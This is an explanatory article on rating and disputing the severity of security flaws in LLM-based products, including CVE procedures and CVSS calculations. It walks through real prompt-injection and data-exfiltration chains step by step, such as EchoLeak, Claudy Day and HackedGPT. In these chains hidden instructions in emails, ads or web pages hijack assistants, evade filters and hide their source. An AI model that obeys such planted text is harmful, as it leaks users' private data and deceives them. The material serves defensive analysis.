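# How the severity of security vulnerabilities in LLM-based products is assessed and disputed

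## What counts as a security vulnerability in an LLM-based product?

A security vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to do harm. Its severity rating describes how bad it is, based on its impact, meaning what the attacker gains or damages, and on how easy the attack is. The software industry has rated vulnerabilities this way for decades, but the ratings are more contentious for products built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A finder, the person or firm that discovers an attack, may publish it as critical, while the vendor that makes the product rates it lower or replies that the product is working as intended. Neither is neutral, since many finders are security firms with products to sell and vendors are rating their own products.

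Part of the disagreement is about whether a vulnerability exists at all. The usual reference point is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier, also called a CVE. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that can be exploited with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", or as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" is important for LLM-based products because nobody can list in advance everything that an assistant working in plain language must never do for a stranger.

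### How the product works

An LLM-based product is software in which a large language model reads input and produces text or takes actions. Besides the model, its parts include the user interface, the databases, the interfaces to other programs and the code that processes input and output, according to *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to such systems.

When a user types a request, the vendor's code assembles one long text for the model to read. It contains the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as a mailbox search or a command line. It also contains the conversation so far and any content the product has retrieved, such as documents or web pages. The model continues this text. If it writes an answer, the user sees it. If it requests a tool, the code runs the tool,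 often with the permissions of the user's own account, adds the result to the text and returns the whole text to the model. A product that carries out tasks this way is an agent. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools and data. With MCP, even a tool's description may come from an outsider.

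*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, ranks the inputs to an LLM by how much trust they deserve. The model trainer's hard rules have absolute authority. The platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message follow in that order. Web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, tool outputs and MCP tool descriptions should have no authority.

The model receives all of it as one stream, and nothing enforces the ranking. An attacker can therefore put instructions where the product expects only information. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that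 scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it.

The title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Developers can prevent that attack completely with parameterised queries, which keep the database engine from treating the user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to favour the right instructions or by marking off untrusted passages, but David C doubts that anything will stop it entirely. Six months later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security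 risks, still called it an "unresolved problem".

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges. On that view, the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The same injected sentence might corrupt a summary in a chatbot without tools but delete everything in a database if an agent has access to one. Current models are generally susceptible to injection, so a severity rating has to depend heavily on what the vendor has connected to the model.

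### A hypothetical email assistant

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox and fetch web pages. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the assistant. The mailbox also holds a message with a password-reset code for one of the user's accounts. When the user asks for a summary of the new mail, the vendor's software includes both messages in the model's input. The model follows the attacker's instructions, and the assistant fetches a page on the attacker's site with the reset code in the URL. The attacker then reads the code in the site's access log. Security researchers call such an unauthorised transfer of data exfiltration.

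When a prompt injection in an email directs someone's assistant, it is hard to identify a broken component. The mail server delivers an email, the web tool fetches a page, and the user has given the assistant access to both. The attack violates an implicit policy that sending someone an email does not entitle the sender to direct that person's assistant. Google, at least, treats a very similar attack as a bug. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives one of Google's own examples of a qualifying report, an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account.

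### Software flaws, injections and jailbreaks

Many reports about LLM-based products concern ordinary flaws in the code around the model. Moia and colleagues mention a flaw in the open-source software underneath ChatGPT that leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details. A flaw like that could occur in any web service, and the established rules cover it. Another example is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) through a misconfigured storage account. Microsoft kept this in its existing information-disclosure category when it first published severity guidance for AI in 2023, as *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains.

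The email assistant belongs with a different group of reports, in which prompt injection harms someone other than the attacker. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a real case that came to light in September 2026, a set of weaknesses named SalesBleed in the agents that Salesforce sells to businesses. Attackers could use prompt injection to access customer records and send them out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The report called the weaknesses zero-click, meaning that the attack needs no action by the victim. Whether the email attack is zero-click is debatable, because the user clicked on nothing in the attacker's message but did ask for a summary. The answer affects the severity rating, because Microsoft rates an injection that exposes another user's data Critical if it needs no user interaction and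 Important, one grade lower, if it needs some.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its maker meant it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026), who also receives the forbidden text. If nobody else's data or account is involved, vendors generally do not treat a jailbreak as a security vulnerability. Microsoft classifies harmful content as in scope or out of scope for investigation, without a severity rating. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, though it runs private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological risks. Jailbreaks can still cause serious harm. Instructions for making a pathogen could hurt people who have never used the product, but that harm does not come from breaching the separation between its users.

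These groups overlap, so who is harmed is a better guide to a report's worth than which technique the attacker used. A user can also inject prompts directly, to override the developer's instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reveals a company's pricing algorithm. The request would be acceptable in an internal audit, so the model's safety training gives it no reason to refuse, and an agent that resists every jailbreak may still comply. The victim is the business that deployed the agent. *SoK* finds that injections reuse techniques from jailbreak research, such as assigning the model a persona. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that an injection that hijacks an agent may then cause unsafe use of tools.

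A vendor can change what it counts as a vulnerability. In 2023 Microsoft listed system prompt extraction among its new vulnerability types, but it now states that extracting a service's system prompt is not a vulnerability.

A CVE Program rule that is not specific to AI applies to many injection reports. CNAs, the bodies that assign CVEs, should not treat the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability in itself, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Under this rule, showing that some rewording gets past an injection filter is usually not enough to establish a vulnerability, and the finder also has to show what an attacker could gain.

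### From the finder to the public record

A finder normally reports to the vendor first, either directly or through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports that meet its rules. The finder may propose a severity, but it isn't binding, and the vendor's security team makes its own assessment. Microsoft's team compares the report with the company's published classification and considers how easy the attack is. OpenAI may move a report between its safety bounty and its separate security bounty at this stage. Whoever runs the bounty decides on payment separately from the severity rating.

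If the vulnerability is going to be public, the next step is to seek a CVE identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). The vendor itself is often the CNA with the first right to assign one. If the vendor refuses, the process depends on whether the finder has already published. For a public vulnerability, the CVE Program gives the vendor's CNA 72 hours to respond. If it declines or does not answer, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign the identifier. If the finding is unpublished and the vendor says it is not a vulnerability, the finder has to use the programme's dispute procedure. A finder who has kept quiet at the vendor's request therefore has a less direct way to challenge a refusal than one who has published.

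A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must not refuse to assign a CVE solely because the product is AI or runs in the cloud. Most of the criteria are recommendations, so CNAs otherwise have considerable discretion. One recommendation is to disclose a vulnerability and assign a CVE if people outside the vendor need to act on it or assess their risk. This reason is weaker when an assistant runs entirely on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can fix the vulnerability without customers installing anything. The potential for significant harm is a separate reason to assign a CVE, and it applies equally to hosted products. The CVE Program tells CNAs to err on the side of assigning a CVE when in doubt.

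A CVE record must name an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. The source must be online by the time the record is published, and is often the vendor's advisory to customers. A severity score is not required, but the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can add one, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. If the CNA is the vendor, this score is the vendor's own rating in another format. The finder can publish a write-up with a different rating.

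The CVE normally appears within about an hour in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. NIST used to add its own severity score even where the CNA had supplied one, so someone with no stake in the product checked the severity. It ended this practice in April 2026 because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were still climbing (NIST, 2026). Its staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, a record, but could not keep up. NIST now prioritizes vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and those in software that the US federal government uses or in a defined class of critical software. Its analysts can still score a CVE on request, or if they notice that an existing score does not fit the CVSS guidelines or the public evidence. For a typical LLM-based product, though, the vendor's score is now more likely to be the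 only one in the database.

### Severity, risk, bounty and priority

A severity rating does not settle how much risk a vulnerability poses to a particular organisation, though people quote ratings as if they settled this and several other matters. The flaw in the email assistant is the same everywhere, but a firm whose accounts never send reset codes by email has much less to lose from it than one whose accounts all do. NVD's *CVE FAQs* state that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, gives the example of a bank and an entertainment app that have an identical vulnerability with an identical score but face quite different consequences. Barlow's employer, the bug bounty platform Intigriti, sells severity tables tailored to each customer and so profits from this argument, but NVD draws the same distinction and has nothing comparable to sell.

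Bounties follow severity only loosely. Traditional programmes pay by severity grade, as Barlow describes, and Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays only for vulnerabilities that meet a minimum severity. But Google also pays according to the product. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $15,000 for exfiltrating sensitive data from Google's flagship and standard products, and $10,000 from the rest. OpenAI set up its safety bounty partly for problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability, so a payment doesn't prove that there was one. Neither finders nor vendors can therefore prove how severe a problem is by citing the size of the reward.

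Repair priority is the order in which people fix vulnerabilities. Microsoft commits to prioritizing Important and Critical issues, so severity largely determines the order there. Elsewhere, evidence of real attacks can matter more than the severity score, and the effort required for the repair also matters. For example, the vendor of the email assistant could quickly stop it from fetching URLs that the user has not approved. This would close the route by which the reset code left the mailbox, but the model would remain just as open to injection.

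## What must be true before an attack can work?

The email assistant described earlier leaks the reset code only if the attacker knows the user's address, the mailbox holds a code, the assistant can fetch web pages, and the user asks for a summary. A disclosure, the finder's published account of an attack, should list these preconditions in a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and what the product should protect.

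Readers often have to piece the threat model together themselves. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, by Luz (2026) of the security firm Oasis Security, does have a threat model section for "Claudy Day", an attack on Anthropic's assistant Claude. The section assumes a working prompt injection and no add-ons, and it defines the attacker's goal as sending sensitive data somewhere the attacker controls. But the document doesn't describe the victim's part in the attack until seven pages later.

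The vendor may get a fuller account of an attack than the public does. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a blog post about attacks that spread through Word documents, lists what Microsoft received: steps to reproduce the attack, videos, the exact prompts and the "environmental assumptions", meaning the preconditions.

### The preconditions one by one

Some attacks require almost no starting access. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three ways of stealing data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files, in which the attacker only has to send an email. At the other extreme, the attacker needs an account inside the target organisation. A good report names the required permission and the people who normally hold it, though reports tend to omit who those people are. A flaw that requires special permissions can still be severe. *CVE-2026-4764*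 (INCIBE, 2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes a flaw in a Google chatbot platform that only a logged-in user with specific roles could exploit. It has a score of 9.4 out of 10 because that user could potentially take over the whole cloud project.

An attack also needs a route by which the attacker's text reaches the model. Reports usually describe this route well but give much less detail about how often the product would take it. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, a set of seven vulnerabilities and techniques against ChatGPT, includes an injection from a web page that ChatGPT finds by searching. To test it, the researchers built sites on niche topics with distinctive names, then asked ChatGPT about one of them, a team called the LLM Ninjas. ChatGPT found the page and followed its instructions. The test proves that the route exists, but it leaves open whether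 an attacker's page could outrank real mortgage sites when someone asks about mortgages.

Victims' actions deserve a complete list, including approvals and follow-up messages. Finders tend to count only the memorable ones, such as clicking a link.

An attack may also depend on which tools the model can call and what each is allowed to access. Claudy Day uses Claude's ability to run code and to search the user's past chats, both of which are tools. Luz stresses that the attack needs "no integrations, no tools, no MCP servers", meaning that the user need not have added any. That makes the attack more widely applicable, but an administrator who reads "no tools" will not learn which built-in features made it possible.

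A report should also give the version, the mode, any setting that differs from the default, and the protections that were on during the test. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Atlassian's workplace assistant that worked even though the organisation had restricted web search. Without that detail, a customer with the same restrictions would reasonably assume they were safe.

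Last, the attacker needs a way to get the stolen data out. Willison (2025), commenting on an earlier Copilot attack called EchoLeak, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a means of exfiltration in one system. This last step can be the hardest. In Claudy Day, Claude's code ran in a sandbox (a restricted environment) that blocked connections to unapproved servers, and Claude refused to fetch suspicious-looking addresses. But the sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's programming interface, where anyone with an account can store files, so the attack uploaded the data to the attacker's account.

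The amount of data an attack can send out limits its impact, but reports rarely discuss this in detail. Anthropic's file storage accepted files of up to 500 MB, while Tenable's attack on ChatGPT sent data out one letter at a time, through links that OpenAI's safety check already trusted. That method could steal a reset code but would be impractical for an archive of contracts. An attack that deletes or alters something only needs a tool with permission to do so, because no data has to leave.

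### Zero-click and one-click

The terms "zero-click" and "one-click" are older than LLM-based products. An attack is zero-click if it runs to completion without the victim doing anything after the attacker has acted. It is one-click if it needs a single action from the victim, typically opening a link that the attacker made. Apple defines a zero-click chain as a remote attack with no user interaction and pays up to $2 million for one that works against its devices, compared with up to $1 million for a one-click chain.

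On that definition, the attack on the email assistant is not zero-click, because it required the user to ask for a summary. It isn't one-click in the usual sense either, because the user never opened anything from the attacker.

Finders generally call such an attack zero-click. They count only the actions an attacker has to trick someone into taking, not those the victim would have taken anyway. Tenable uses "0-click" when the victim only asks ChatGPT a question, and "1-click" when the victim follows a link that automatically submits the attacker's prompt. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes a sequence that requires the user to send Copilot a request, yet Simonovich calls all three attacks zero-click.

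The finders are partly right to call the attack zero-click, because the user sees nothing suspicious and training about dodgy links won't help. But the attack works only if the employee uses Copilot, whereas a true zero-click attack on a phone requires no action from its owner. "No action beyond ordinary use", followed by the name of the action, would be more accurate than either label. An agent that processes every incoming email without being asked could be open to a zero-click attack in the full sense.

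Whether a flaw is rated as needing user interaction affects its numerical score as well as Microsoft's grade. GitLab's advisory database has two entries for flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose ratings differ only on user interaction. The flaw that needs none scores 7.5 (High), and the one that needs it scores 6.5 (Medium). According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), the security firm Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack chain against Copilot, as critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 and cited the click it required.

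Each label describes a single attack, so attacks on the same product can have different labels. PromptArmor calls its attack on Rovo zero-click, but Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports a different flaw in the same assistant that needed a crafted link.

### Three disclosures compared

The following three attacks have preconditions with little in common. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* concerns a coding assistant in the editor Visual Studio Code. Claudy Day starts from a search result. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) concerns Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer-service chatbots.

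| Attack | Attacker's start | Victim's action | Configuration | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name (Tenable) | Can place files in a project that the victim will open | Opens the project, sends the assistant any message, approves some actions | Copilot Chat 0.28.0 in Agent mode | A script runs on the victim's computer and sends out a file |
| Claudy Day (Luz) | Has an advertising account and a free Anthropic account | Searches for Claude, clicks an ad, presses Enter on a prompt already in the box | Default Claude session with past chats | A past conversation goes to the attacker |
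| Rogue Agent (Varonis) | Can edit one of the company's chatbots | None by the company; its customers chat as usual | Chatbots that use custom code and share a Google Cloud project | The attacker reads conversations and writes messages as any of those chatbots |

The file-name attack works because the editor includes the names of a project's files in the model's input, so a name can carry an instruction. Tenable rated it Medium and was unusually frank about its limits. The advisory gives the exact versions and the model, and reports that the attack failed on some attempts and that some actions needed the user's approval. It also reports that an attacker who adds fewer files to the project needs the victim to approve more actions. The demonstration sent out a macOS system file, which proves that data can leave the computer but doesn't show that anything valuable did.

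The steps omit one precondition, which is whether the testers chose to trust the folder. Users make this choice through a Visual Studio Code feature called Workspace Trust. Microsoft replied that Workspace Trust should deal with the problem and that the report did not describe a security vulnerability.

Luz's Claudy Day report has "One Click" in its title, but the victim has to click the ad and then press Enter. The link fills Claude's prompt box with harmless-looking text and hidden instructions from the attacker. ChatGPT's equivalent feature submitted the prompt automatically, so the comparable attack in *HackedGPT* took only one click. The extra keystroke is a small obstacle for someone who came to use Claude anyway, although they didn't write the request in the box. The hidden text becomes visible once the user sends it, but the data may already have been stolen by then.

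The severity of Rogue Agent depends mainly on who could hold the permission it requires. Dialogflow's Code Blocks let developers add their own Python code to a chatbot, and all the chatbots in a project that use them share one environment. A file in that environment controlled how everyone's code ran, and any Code Block could overwrite it. Varonis called this "a catastrophic breach of trust" resting on a single overlooked permission, and the headline of *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) includes the phrase "just a single edit permission". According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker who had that permission would realistically be a malicious insider or someone who had already taken over a developer's account.

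The rating should also leave out anything the attacker could already do without the flaw. Someone with permission to edit a chatbot can already change what it tells customers. The flaw added access to the other chatbots in the project, and it let the attacker restore the original code on screen while the malicious version kept running. If a company had granted that permission across the whole project, the attacker could already edit every chatbot in it, and the flaw would mainly have helped them hide the changes.

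### How a chain combines preconditions

Claudy Day is a chain, an attack that uses several weaknesses in sequence. A chain requires everything that each step requires, except what an earlier step provides. Uploading the stolen conversation requires control of the model, which the injection provides. The injection requires the victim to open a crafted link, and a flaw in Anthropic's website made it possible to disguise that link as an ad for claude.com. The whole chain therefore requires Google to approve the ad, and a person with an account and a revealing chat history to search for Claude, click the ad and press Enter.

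This explains how minor flaws can add up to a serious one. Moshe Bernstein of Tenable made the point about the ChatGPT findings, telling SecurityBrief UK that "individually, these flaws seem small" but together form a complete attack. It also explains why a chain can never be easier than its hardest remaining condition. Suppose that half of the people who see the ad click on it, half of those press Enter, and half of those have a past chat worth stealing. The attack then succeeds against one viewer in eight. (The figures are invented.)

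People overstate severity when they combine the impact of the most damaging attack with the preconditions of the easiest one. A hurried reader of *HackedGPT* could easily make this mistake, because its opening points mention the theft of private information and, separately, victims who were "simply asking ChatGPT a question". But the part of ChatGPT that reads web pages had no access to the user's memories, and Tenable's demonstration that starts from a plain search ends with a manipulated answer. The demonstration that steals private data requires the user to ask for a summary of a blog post with a malicious comment and then send a follow-up message.

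A search could still lead to theft, because Tenable also showed that an injection can plant a memory that leaks data with every later message. An accurate rating of that version of the attack would include the memory feature and the later message among the preconditions.

Readers could make the same error with Claudy Day. The attack chain needs no integrations, and Luz adds that an injected prompt could read files and send messages if the victim has them. Both statements are fair, but it would be wrong to combine them and conclude that the attack can read files without integrations.

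Evidence that each step of an attack works is also not enough to show that the whole chain works. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats a chain in which every step has been demonstrated as a synthesised scenario until someone observes the whole chain. Apple similarly pays smaller bounties for components that nobody can link together. Luz documents Claudy Day mostly step by step, showing the ad in preview and the stolen file arriving in the attacker's storage. This makes the whole chain very plausible, since little could go wrong between the steps.

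Alternative routes, by contrast, make an attack easier, because only one of them has to work. AIAIAI.FYI gives three dates for Microsoft's fixes for the ReLeak attacks: September 17, November 11 and November 15. Someone who rated each path separately in October would have found one closed, but an attacker could still have used either of the other two.

### When normal use looks like an obstacle

Vendors, and anyone else who wants a low rating, can make the opposite mistake by listing an everyday event as if it were unlikely. The file-name attack, for example, requires the user to send a message to the assistant, but practically everyone who uses the product does that, and Tenable found that "hello" was enough.

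A rater needs to estimate how often the condition holds among likely targets during the time the attacker can wait. A malicious email can sit in a mailbox for weeks. If each request to the assistant has a 2% chance of retrieving it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 requests does so is about 87%. A rater who considered only a single request would call retrieval unlikely, even though it would be the normal outcome over a month of work.

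Some user actions make an attack harder. Microsoft was entitled to count the click in SearchLeak, because the victim had to follow the attacker's link and some people wouldn't. It would have a much weaker case for counting a request to Copilot, since Copilot exists to answer requests. Approval prompts fall in between. They stop an attack if the user reads them, but Tenable points out that people may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script is a plausible step in many software projects.

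### Counting who is exposed

When disclosures state how many people an attack could affect, the number is often just the number of users. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* says, "If you use Claude, you were exposed". Tenable writes that the hundreds of millions of people who use LLMs every day could be vulnerable, although its attacks were on ChatGPT. Varonis mentions that 80% of the Fortune 500 use AI agents, but that figure covers agents of every kind and doesn't show how many of these companies used Dialogflow's Code Blocks.

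Press coverage can also overstate how many people an attack could affect. According to CPO Magazine's *Claude “Claudy Day” Attack Chain Leverages Vulnerability in Search Results*, the target didn't need an account, but someone without an account has no past conversations to steal.

A better count of the people at risk starts with all users and excludes those who don't meet a precondition that the attacker can't arrange. That means leaving out people without the vulnerable version, feature or data, but still counting people who haven't yet received a malicious email, because the attacker can send one. Varonis counts this way elsewhere in its report, where it limits the risk to organisations whose Dialogflow chatbots used Code Blocks.

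In an invented example, 1,000 organisations use the platform, 200 have a chatbot with Code Blocks, and 80 have two or more such chatbots in the same project. The hidden takeover of a chatbot could affect 200 organisations, and the spread from one chatbot to another could affect 80. Requiring edit permission doesn't reduce the number of organisations exposed in either case, because every organisation has somebody who can edit its chatbots, but it does make an attack on any one of them less likely.

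Vendors often cite the number of known victims, which is usually zero. A Google spokesperson said the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" from Rogue Agent, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). This doesn't show how many customers an attacker could have reached, and it depends on what Google could detect. Varonis found that Google's logging service for customers recorded neither the overwritten file nor the injected code. Google runs the environment and may have better records, but a customer relying on those logs could have been a victim without knowing it.

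## How does the standard scoring system turn an attack into a number?

Raters usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to turn what an attack requires and what it achieves into a number. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the system. Microsoft and NVD both used version 3.1, defined in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, to score the flaw behind EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft scored it 9.3 and NVD scored it 7.5.

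The rater chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and a formula converts the choices into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish the choices, abbreviated in a vector string. For example, AV:N means that the Attack Vector is Network. The vector string is more useful than the score in a dispute because it shows which judgement the two sides disagree about.

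### The eight base metrics

| Metric | What it records | Values and their constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), High 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) |
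| User Interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches resources under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed, which use different equations |
| Confidentiality (C) | Disclosure of information | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | Loss of trustworthiness in information | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
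| Availability (A) | Loss of access to the affected component | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

In the Attack Vector metric, Network includes attacks from anywhere on the internet, while Adjacent requires the attacker to be on the same local network or a similarly restricted one. Local covers an attacker at the keyboard and one who relies on a user to open a malicious file.

The Scope metric records whether a flaw in a component under one security authority harms resources under another. A security authority is whatever controls access to a set of resources, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. The scope changes, for example, when a program breaks out of a virtual machine and reads the host computer's files.

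Confidentiality is High if the attacker gets everything in the affected component, or gets only part of it but the disclosure does direct, serious harm, as with an administrator's password. It is Low if the attacker can't control what leaks or the amount is limited. Integrity has a similar division between High and Low. Availability concerns the service rather than its data, so FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* treats the deletion of a website's files as an integrity loss if the server keeps running. Tricking an agent into wiping a database would therefore usually count as an integrity loss too.

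For every choice, the rater assumes that the attacker already knows the product's weaknesses and default defences, and counts only what the attacker gains from the flaw. The impact should be a reasonable final outcome that the rater is confident an attacker could achieve.

### The formula

In FIRST's equations, each metric stands for its constant in the table:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

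ISS = 1 − [(1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Impact (scope unchanged) = 6.42 × ISS
Impact (scope changed)   = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Base score (scope unchanged) = Roundup(min[Impact + Exploitability, 10])
Base score (scope changed)   = Roundup(min[1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10])
```

ISS is the impact sub-score. Roundup rounds up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0, no matter how easy the attack is.

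The constants in the CVSS formula reflect expert judgment rather than measurement. FIRST's special interest group for CVSS sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to tune the formula until it roughly reproduced the bands. The group accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a combination of metrics that its experts considered High can score from 6.6 to 9.3. Scores are therefore less precise than their decimal place suggests. NIST (2022) noted that no ground truth for CVSS measurements had been available, and that the equations represent the maintainers' expert opinion.

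Two optional groups of metrics can adjust the base score. Temporal metrics reduce it when, for example, no exploit code is available or the vendor has released a fix. Environmental metrics let customers rescore the flaw for their own circumstances.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), the head of the team, which is now Cato AI Labs, details the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attack starts when an attacker outside a company emails one of its employees.

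The email's instructions are meant for Copilot but worded as if they were for the employee. The email never mentions AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier did not block it. The attacker repeats the instructions under headings about subjects employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave, which makes Copilot more likely to pick up part of the email when it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats.

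When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. It selects the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the web address of an image. Copilot was supposed to remove external links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format.

The employee's browser then tries to load the image, which sends the image's address, including the secret, over the network. Copilot's web page allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it. The request therefore reached the attacker's server through that service. The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer would not show the employee where the instructions came from.

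Aim had already found two versions of the attack that, unlike the Teams route, required an extra step from the victim. In one, the employee had to click a link in Copilot's answer. In the other, which sent the data out through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, the employee had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

The attack could send out anything in the model's input, including the chat history, documents Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and organisation. It couldn't send out everything the employee could open at once, because Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to a question. But each new question that led Copilot to retrieve the email could leak something else.

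According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that draws heavily on Aim's account, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. The CVE and Aim's findings became public on June 11. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts.

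Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that criminals could use against an LLM application, and recommends Aim's own product for blocking attacks of this kind. Willison sees it as an extended variant of an exfiltration technique already known from a dozen products. Whether the attack is new does not affect its CVSS score.

### Why the two scores differ

The vulnerability database GCVE includes both scores in its copy of the CVE record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft and NVD agreed on six of the eight metrics. Both rated the attack as remote and low in complexity, with no privileges or user interaction required, a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability. NVD chose unchanged scope and no integrity loss, while Microsoft chose changed scope and a low integrity loss.

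Exploitability is the same in both cases:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

NVD's impact sub-score is simply 0.56, the constant for a high loss of confidentiality. Adding a low integrity loss raises it to 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.6568. The other steps are in this table:

| Scope and integrity | Impact | Impact + Exploitability | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, None (NVD) | 3.595 | 7.482 | 7.482 | 7.5 |
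| Changed, None | 3.993 | 7.880 | 7.880 × 1.08 = 8.510 | 8.6 |
| Unchanged, Low | 4.217 | 8.104 | 8.104 | 8.2 |
| Changed, Low (Microsoft) | 4.717 | 8.604 | 8.604 × 1.08 = 9.293 | 9.3 |

Changing only the scope raises NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the low integrity loss raises it to 9.3. Most of the scope effect comes from the factor of 1.08, which also raises the exploitability half of the score. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* shows that NVD uses the same equations, so the whole gap comes from the different judgements about scope and integrity.

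The vendor gave the higher score here, so vendors do not always play down their own flaws. The labels "High" and "Critical" also make the gap look larger than it is, because both 7.5 and 9.3 lie within the range that FIRST's formula allows for a flaw its experts would have considered High.

Microsoft's vector also included temporal metrics for unproven exploit code, an official fix and a confirmed report, which lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1. "Unproven" is a generous rating for an attack that Aim had demonstrated to Microsoft. Rating it as a proof of concept would give 8.4, although FIRST's definition also refers to whether the code is available.

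### Metrics that fit prompt injection badly

Even the metrics that Microsoft and NVD agreed on can be disputed. The next table changes one of these metrics at a time and keeps the rest of each vector the same.

| Change | NVD's score | Microsoft's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| The employee's question counts as user interaction | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Attack complexity is High | 5.9 | 7.5 |
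| Confidentiality loss is Low | 5.3 | 7.2 |

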